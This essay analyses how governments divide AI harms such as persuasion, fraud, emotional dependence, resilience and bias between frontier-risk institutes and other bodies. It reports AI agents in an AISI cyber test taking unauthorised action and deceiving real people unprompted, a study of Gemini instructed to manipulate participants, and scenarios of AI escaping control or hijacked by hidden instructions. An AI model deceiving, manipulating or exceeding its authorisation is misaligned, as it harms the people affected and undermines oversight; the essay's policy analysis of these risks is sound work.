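DeepMind's researchers explained their method in March 2026 in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They consider a manipulative attempt wrong in itself, whether or not it succeeds, because it does not respect the person's right to think the matter through. A successful attempt may or may not leave the person worse off.

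The researchers ran nine studies on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. For half of these participants, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other half, they gave it the same goal without the tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

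Afterwards participants rated their opinion again and could act on it. They could sign a petition or use part of a bonus to donate, invest or get a trial supply of a supplement. Unlike the real campaigns in AISI's petition experiments, the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

| Subject | Outcomes on which the chatbot beat the cards | Effect of telling it to manipulate |
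|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthening opinions, reversing opinions, signing a petition | No clear difference |
| Investments | Strengthening opinions, reversing opinions, investing a bonus | Larger effect on strengthening opinions only |
| Health supplements | Reversing opinions, but only when told to manipulate | Larger effect on reversing opinions |

In the health studies, the chatbot without manipulative instructions strengthened opinions less than the cards did. Participants found it repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because its safeguards on medical advice made its answers cautious. The cards were also unusually persuasive in these studies, possibly because the researchers presented them as reviews from other users.

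To measure attempts at manipulation, the researchers had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they had not. This more than threefold increase produced no clear gain in persuasion about policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes of opinion, and disparaging other groups with larger ones. These correlations don't establish cause, since a model might appeal to guilt because a participant was already resisting persuasion.

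Efficacy, as the researchers use the term, includes ordinary persuasion. A chatbot told not to deceive did about as well on policy questions as one told to manipulate, so much of the effect probably came from arguments, or from participants holding a conversation instead of reading cards. That fits AISI's finding that facts persuade better than emotional techniques. It also makes a threshold for manipulation awkward to apply, because a company could count a good explanation as a danger if it measures only changes of opinion, or miss a very persuasive model if it counts only manipulative cues.

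The study tested one model, so it provides no evidence on whether manipulation grows with capability. It does cover more countries and subjects than AISI's largest persuasion experiments, which used British adults and political issues. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and that success in one subject did not predict success in another. The chatbot did best on investments, where it got people to commit bonus money to a fictitious fund. That is close to investment fraud, although participants thought they were testing a legitimate platform and had little to lose. The researchers leave companionship and romance to future work.

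Besides its rules on systemic risk, the EU's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Researchers cannot ethically do significant harm to volunteers in such tests, so Akbulut and colleagues looked for small effects, reasoning that a little harm to each person may add up to a lot across a society.

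### How two scientific documents sort the harms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and 29 national governments backed, reviews the evidence on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, including all four harms. It sorts risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Fraud and persuasion are under malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. Fraud is in the chapter on AI-generated content and criminal activity, and persuasion is in the one on influence and manipulation.

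The International AI Safety Report puts emotional dependence under systemic risks, next to jobs, in a chapter on human autonomy that also covers people's reliance on AI for thinking. The report uses "systemic" for harm that arises from wide use across society, whereas in EU law a single terrorist with a capable model can create a systemic risk. This difference in definition explains why EU law classes biological weapons as a systemic risk and the report does not.

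The report covers societal resilience in a chapter of its part on risk management, alongside technical safeguards and the special problems of open-weight models, and does not include it among the risks. This is sensible, since resilience is a defence against those risks.

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities from a May 2026 conference. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AISI, the EU AI Office, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All contributors took part as individuals. The 2025 edition had three parts, on assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release, and resilience was a subsection of the third. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes resilience a fourth part.

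The contributors made the change because growing numbers of incidents showed that preventing harm was not enough. Much of their argument concerns open-weight models, which they estimate trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them or stop people from removing the safeguards. The new part covers monitoring of the whole AI ecosystem, responses to incidents, and infrastructure for AI agents, such as ways to identify them. It opens with the effects of AI on education, work, equality and political radicalisation. The contributors call these effects diffuse and hard to study, which they treat as a reason for more research. AISI also described economic effects as diffuse, and gave that as a reason to leave them out of its Trends Report.

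The contributors place emotional dependence under risk assessment. Chatbots had been involved in suicides and had sometimes supported vulnerable people's harmful beliefs and plans. They want the effects on mental health tested in trials that start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do. They cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that talk of attachment and dependence rose sharply almost six months before journalists reported on it. AISI used similar material when it counted posts during outages. The Reddit result suggests that such monitoring can give useful warning even if it cannot establish how many people are affected.

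The document lists manipulation as a dangerous capability alongside cyber, biological and nuclear knowledge, and includes persuasion among the abilities that could help an AI system escape human control. Fraud gets less attention. The summary for policymakers covers seven areas, including child safety, mental health and AI agents in the economy, but none is specifically about fraud. The priority closest to fraud is stopping attackers from hijacking agents through hidden instructions.

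### What explains the differences

In this table, "partly included" means that a body covers only some forms of the harm or leaves its inclusion to be judged case by case. The entries for the two companies cover only their frameworks for severe risks, not everything they test.

| Body or document | Mass persuasion | Fraud and other crime | Emotional dependence | Societal resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
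| AISI | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| US centre | Partly included (foreign systems) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| EU code of practice | Included | Partly included | Partly included | Partly included |
| OpenAI | Excluded | Not stated | Not stated (tested separately) | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Included | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| International AI Safety Report | Included | Included | Included | Included, as a defence |
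| Singapore Consensus | Included | Partly included | Included | Included |

Legal powers explain little of the difference in which harms these bodies cover. AISI and the American centre both depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, yet AISI covers all four harms and the centre covers part of one. Powers have more effect on what a body can find out or enforce. The FTC can demand companies' internal records about AI companions, and the EU can fine a company that ignores manipulation. The EU's powers may also help explain why its compulsory list is short, because each item requires work from companies, which they could challenge.

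The definition of risk best explains why OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ, since they sell similar products in the same countries under the same laws. OpenAI requires that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which counts against including persuasion, and DeepMind has no equivalent requirement. But OpenAI published its criteria in the same document in which it dropped persuasion, so it may have written them to suit a decision it had already made. The broad coverage of the two scientific documents is easier to explain, because their contributors were describing problems for the whole field and did not have to fund the research or carry it out.

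Politics is the more convincing explanation for the difference between Britain and the United States. In November 2024, the American institute hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI institutes, and the agenda included fraud and impersonation with AI-generated content. The Trump administration took office two months later, and the American institute's current remit mentions neither. Both governments renamed their institutes in the first half of 2025 and stressed security, but only British ministers counted fraud and child abuse as security matters.

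Lack of money is a rival explanation. The centre has no permanent leader and a budget about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). On that budget, it could hardly run persuasion trials with tens of thousands of people. But the budget is itself a political decision, and the White House has been taking closer control of the centre. Lutnick invited two White House officials, including the National Cyber Director, to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

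## Whether the frontier-versus-societal distinction holds

The usual contrast between frontier risk and societal harm combines three separate questions: where a harm comes from, how severe it is, and whether it arrives as one event or as an accumulation of small ones. A harm may come from a capability that only the most advanced models have, or from the widespread use of models of any quality. "Frontier" refers to a harm's origin and "catastrophic" to its severity, so a harm can be one without the other.

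Suppose only the newest models can solve the puzzles that stop software from buying up concert tickets. Fans would pay more to touts, a harm caused by frontier models but not a catastrophe. Now suppose every hospital in a country calculates drug doses with the same five-year-old model, and a faulty update corrupts it. Many patients might die in a day, even though the model is far from the frontier.

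*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found a similar confusion in an older division of AI research into near-term and long-term issues. It separated four dimensions: how advanced the AI systems are, and how distant, how certain and how extreme their effects are. Researchers often switched dimensions within one definition, calling an issue near-term if society already faced it but long-term if it required much more advanced AI. That left no obvious place for the lasting effects of AI that already exists, such as a permanent change in what people expect to keep private.

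Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how people argue past each other. One critic answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. Arguments about AISI's remit can go wrong in the same way. One person might say emotional dependence is not a frontier risk because people grow attached to weak models, and another might reply that it may have caused deaths. Both may be right, because the first is talking about the risk's origin and the second about its severity.

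The British government already separates acute risks from chronic ones. The Cabinet Office's National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. It leaves out chronic risks, which gradually erode the economy, communities or national security, because they need a separate process. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of these. A minister told Parliament in February 2026 that the government treats AI as a chronic risk, according to the website Parallel Parliament. But the science department's own register of AI risks includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI, which could happen suddenly. Single harms are easier to classify this way than a whole technology, which is too broad.

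| Harm | Where it mainly comes from | How severe it could be | How it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass persuasion | Training methods, some capability, and above all reach | Very severe if it changes who governs | Small shifts in opinion, which an election can turn into one event |
| Fraud and other crime | Cheap, widely available models; newer capabilities for voice and agents | Severe for some victims, large in total | One victim at a time, unless criminals hijack many agents at once |
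| Emotional dependence | Frequent use and the way developers train chatbots | Mild for most users, possibly fatal for a few | Over weeks or months, one user at a time |
| Weak societal resilience | Wide use, especially of the same few models | Very severe if an essential service fails | A slow build-up, then a sudden failure |

A biological attack carried out with help from a new model would originate at the frontier, be catastrophic and happen suddenly. None of the boundary harms clearly has all three properties. Persuasion and weak resilience are particularly hard to classify as sudden or gradual, because they build up gradually but can end in a sudden event.

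### Small losses that add up

Anyone who sorts harms by severity has to decide which losses to count together. California made that decision in SB 53, a law enacted in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, limits the term to cases where a frontier model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, "arising from a single incident". The model must also have helped to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime. The crimes include theft by false pretence, so a large enough fraud by an autonomous agent would qualify.

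Legislators choose the numbers in such a law. The threshold was more than 100 people in a California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill, and 50 in a later Assembly analysis.

The words "single incident" may matter more than the numbers. Suppose another country adopts a similar law with a £1 billion threshold. In one invented case, an AI agent breaks into a payment company and steals £1.2 billion in a night. In another, AI agents run scams all year and take £3,000 each from 400,000 people, which is the same total.

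| Invented case | Total loss in the year | Largest single loss | Above £1 billion per event? | Above £1 billion per year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theft from a payment company | £1.2 billion | £1.2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 400,000 scams | £1.2 billion | £3,000 | No | Yes |

The yearly loss is the same, but the scams count only if the threshold is annual. SB 53 also does not define "incident," so lawyers could argue about what it means. If one agent ran all 400,000 scams on a single set of instructions, a court might treat them as one incident.

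The two cases deserve somewhat different treatment, but not so different that one loss counts in full and the other as nothing. The overnight theft might bankrupt the company and start a panic at other companies, whereas banks can absorb a slow loss and police can learn from the early scams. However, the 400,000 victims may find it harder to recover than the company's shareholders.

An annual threshold has the opposite fault of including too much. If AI-written junk mail cost each of 55 million adults 10p a day in wasted time, the total would be £2 billion a year, but few people would call that a catastrophe. A better rule would add up only losses that are serious for the person who bears them, which would include the scams and exclude the junk mail. Recorded losses from AI fraud in Britain are still far below any such threshold.

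In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used privacy-preserving software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could leave users with distorted beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. The most common severe problem, a serious potential to distort beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If the true rate were one in 2,000, a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 with this problem.

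Some users asked the chatbot for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them. Others regretted sending messages it had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But the researchers could see only the conversations, so they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. A total shows how large a problem is, but not whether it could become a disaster. Even 50,000 damaging conversations a day would not amount to a catastrophe if the people involved recovered and the separate harms did not make one another worse.

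### Gradual harm that ends in catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that smaller disruptions can add up to an existential risk. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers, a much higher standard than catastrophic risk. Kasirzadeh calls such a risk *decisive* if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over, and *accumulative* if it comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger makes it collapse.

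In her example, set in 2040, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, the public, which no longer trusts official information, riots, and governments too busy at home to cooperate drift into wars. A society not already weakened by these problems might have survived the same attack.

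Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is an awkward example because the world recovered from it. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions, and answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. But she leaves the critical thresholds for later work, and an institute cannot warn about them until they are defined.

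*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how existential risk could arise without a collapse. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that dependence weakens, even if each improvement in AI is small and no AI system is trying to gain power. For example, a government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less need of an educated or contented workforce. Citizens with less economic power might then struggle to defend their political influence, so a loss of influence in one area could cause a loss in another.

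Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, suggest how reliance on chatbots might contribute. People will probably have to compete with others who use AI before they have to compete with AI systems that work alone. If those who let a chatbot make their judgements also work faster, they may win jobs and customers, and important work may gradually stop reflecting what anybody values. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers measured what happened in conversations, not who succeeded at work.

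*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that human wages might disappear but points out that people would still own companies and machines and could tax any income AI systems earned. On this view, the likely danger is that a few owners become extremely powerful, not that all humans lose power. The writer finds a loss of power by all humans convincing mainly if AI systems are misaligned, that is, if they pursue something other than what people want. The writer guesses that if researchers solve the technical problem of alignment, this outcome is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

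The reply also argues that gradual harms should have lower priority, because a slow loss of influence would leave time to understand the problem and respond, whereas an AI takeover might be too late to stop by the time it was obvious. This is a sound argument about what to do first, but it assumes that someone is watching and that people will still have the means to respond. Ownership and taxation depend on a government that enforces them. Someone who loses their savings today can usually earn more, but in an economy without human wages they would have nothing to fall back on if the government stopped protecting them.

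Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts of gradual risk include feedback that makes the harm worse but leave out resistance that could slow it down, such as protest, political conflict or a change in public attitudes. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries and who asks when corrective feedback would stop working. But her scenario contains remarkably little successful opposition for a society that has lost 40% of its old jobs.

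Resistance would not necessarily make the outcome safer. Jedlička gives the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. In the same way, people who expect AI to take their livelihoods might start a serious conflict before any model could take them. A government that monitored only model capabilities would miss this danger.

Even if gradual harm can be existential, testing models may do little to prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the product of many AI systems, and concludes that much of the work of managing it is downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's economic needs are met. Kasirzadeh calls the separation of social and existential risk unsound, but she still proposes dividing the work between institutions.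 She recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to that of nuclear weapons, and a network of separate bodies that monitor particular sectors for accumulating harm and share their findings. Her argument gives governments good reason to take gradual harms seriously, but not to assign them all to one institute.

### One skill behind several harms

A romance fraudster has to work out what someone wants, tell a consistent false story and apply pressure at the right moment. An AI agent that needed a person to let it into a secure system could use the same skills, so research on scams may also be research on loss of control.

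The AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this connection in its research agenda. It describes a game in which human and AI players chat, and one player tries to work out the other's gender while the other may lie. AISI calls the behaviours it measures there a "critical link" in the chain of events that could lead to loss of control. It also plans to use its research on human influence to assess how AI might help attackers trick people during a cyberattack.

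In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations (*Incident Report*, 2026). Some of these actions involved deception that nobody had instructed the agents to use. AISI counted 19 actions across 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by a single model, and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

The incident makes it hard to treat the deception of ordinary people as only a societal problem. It also bears on resilience, since AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. But the agents worked under unusual conditions, with open internet access and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. AISI could not establish how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise, or say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

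The case also shows a gap in AISI's research on persuasion. The agents' most serious attempts to deceive people failed, so the surprise was that they tried at all. In AISI's persuasion experiments, researchers tell a model to persuade, so they measure its skill but not whether it would try without being asked.

An institute could stretch the argument from shared skills to cover almost anything. Fluent writing, for example, is useful for fraud, propaganda, companionship and cyberattacks, but that is no reason to put everything involving it in one remit. A narrower rule would include a boundary harm only if studying it could change the institute's assessment of a more severe risk. Research on deception meets this condition, as would research on whether attached users do what a chatbot asks, so the unpublished donation results from AISI's four-week trial are important. A study of how much money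 pensioners lose to fake investments would not meet it.

### A remit as a division of labour

These arguments seriously weaken the distinction as a theory of harm, but governments also use it to set remits, which divide work and can be useful even if their edges are unclear. Hospitals sensibly have separate departments for cardiology and neurology, although a stroke affects both the blood vessels and the brain. The division becomes dangerous only if neither department takes responsibility for a patient. The Cabinet Office separated acute from chronic risks for a similar practical reason, and did not claim that the chronic ones matter less.

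AI harms can be missed in this way too. Kasirzadeh describes a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps where harm can build up unnoticed. A government that excludes a harm from one institute's remit therefore needs to check that another body covers it.

Capability coupling, meaning that a harm grows as models become more capable, is a workable basis for separating frontier from societal risks because researchers can test for it by comparing weaker and stronger models. Where the coupling exists, testing each new model can give early warning. Otherwise, the money would be better spent on people who know the victims or the services involved. This approach also allows risks to be reclassified as the evidence changes, and it doesn't require agreement on how many deaths make a catastrophe.

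Trends are a poor substitute for such an experiment. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that a growing share had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. The rise was clearest after May 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers were uncertain about the cause. More capable models could explain the rise, but so could a change in who left ratings or users' growing trust in the chatbot. Users also rated these conversations more highly than average, so a developer who trained a model on such ratings might make the problem worse without making the model more capable.

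A more serious weakness of coupling as a rule is that capabilities spread. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier might pose significant catastrophic risk in future. If a year-old open model could already give an attacker all the help needed to build a weapon, a newer model would add little, and a strict coupling test would remove the danger from the institute's remit just as that help became available to everyone. AISI would need to hand responsibility for such a harm to another body instead of dropping it. Written scams have probably reached that point already, and the police and banks are there to take responsibility for them.

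### Whether bias would pass the same tests

A rule for dividing work should also treat similar cases alike. A small firm's biased hiring tool is easy to exclude because it need not involve frontier AI, but bias in a frontier model that millions of people use is harder to exclude.

Suppose a popular assistant advises women to ask for £1,000 a year less than men with the same qualifications. If 500,000 women follow the advice and are paid £1,000 less as a result, they lose £500 million a year in total. These figures are invented, but such a loss could easily go unnoticed, because each woman sees only the advice she receives.

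To be a priority for AISI's resilience team, a harm must be serious, enabled by current or near-term frontier AI, and feasible for the team to track and reduce. The team made emotional dependence a priority under these criteria, and the salary bias would meet them too. Losing £1,000 a year is much less serious than the worst cases of dependence, but more serious than the mild attachment that most affected users experience. The bias would also be easier to measure than dependence, because the paired comparison that works for hiring tools would work here without volunteers. Nobody has shown that either harm grows as models become more capable, and neither threatens national security.

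The best reason for treating discrimination differently from attachment to chatbots is that Britain already has an equality regulator and employment tribunals, but no comparable body for attachment. This is a fair point about ordinary hiring but a weaker one about the assistant, because the employer may have treated every applicant equally, and a woman who received worse advice would first have to find out what the assistant told men. Universities could run the test on any public chatbot, but academic and company researchers have also run trials on loneliness and attachment, so the availability of outside research doesn't separate the two.

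The existence of other bodies that cover a subject does not decide whether it stays in the remit. Fraud would be the first subject to be excluded on that ground, but ministers kept it when they excluded bias.

AISI could report on bias without deciding what counts as fair, a decision that a minister might say a government institute should not make. It could report the gap in salary advice without saying what the right salary is, just as it reports how far a chatbot moves opinions without saying which opinion is right. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes discriminatory profiling among the disruptions that weaken society, so anyone who uses the argument from accumulation to include persuasion in the remit should also include serious discrimination.

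The nature of the harm therefore does not explain why AISI's remit includes dependence but not bias. Part of the explanation is that other bodies can address bias, but the same is true of fraud, which AISI does cover. The remaining difference is that ministers ruled out bias. Elected ministers are entitled to set a public body's priorities, but they should defend this one as a political choice, because it does not follow from AISI's published criteria.

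### Three ways to draw a remit

A government could draw a clearer line by how severe a harm is, how closely it is tied to AI capabilities, or whether addressing it takes work that only the institute can do. The table shows which harms each rule would bring into the institute's remit on current evidence, with severity measured per event.

| Harm | By severity | By capability coupling | By what only the institute can do |
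|---|---|---|---|
| Mass persuasion | In, because it might decide an election | Partly in: the evidence is firm only for models with the same training | In for tests of unreleased models |
| Fraud and other crime | Mostly out, unless one agent could steal on a huge scale | Probably in for agents and voice, out for written scams | In for tests of safeguards before release |
| Emotional dependence | Out | Out until someone compares equally warm weak and strong models | In for checks on how unreleased models behave |
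| Weak societal resilience | In | In where a failure depends on how models behave | Mostly out, apart from technical advice to regulators |
| Bias in a frontier model | Out | Out on present evidence | In for tests before release |

Severity is the easiest rule to explain to the public, and it keeps attention on the worst outcomes. But its results depend heavily on how officials count harm. If the threshold applied to total harm over a year, fraud would fall within the remit, and emotional dependence might too if enough users came to serious harm. The rule also ignores the institute's expertise. It would include the failure of a power grid because the consequences are grave, although the grid operator's engineers may be much better placed to prevent it.

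Capability coupling suits an institute whose staff are experts on models. But if AISI excluded every harm until someone had demonstrated coupling, it might never run the experiment that would show whether the harm belonged in its remit. A sensible version would let AISI run one trial comparing weaker and stronger models, then continue the work or pass it on depending on the result. AISI already has most of what it needs for such a trial on emotional dependence, since it has run a large trial and knows how to adjust a model's warmth.

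The third rule divides tasks instead of harms. AISI would check an unreleased chatbot for signs that it encourages attachment, while universities and health researchers studied what happens to people who use it for years. AISI would also test whether a new agent obeys fraudulent instructions hidden in an invoice, while banks worked out who should repay the victim. This makes good use of AISI's unusual access to models, but developers can withdraw that access. The rule would also bring in tests for bias, so ministers who adopted it would have to stop excluding bias or state openly that it is an exception.

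The rules can also be combined. AISI could use the third rule to decide which tasks to take on, coupling to decide which of those to repeat for each new model, and severity to decide which to do first. Checking whether a model deceives people without being told to would then come before checking whether it is too affectionate, because deception might contribute to a loss of control. But the affection check needs only 100 prompts and an AI grader, so leaving it out would save very little.
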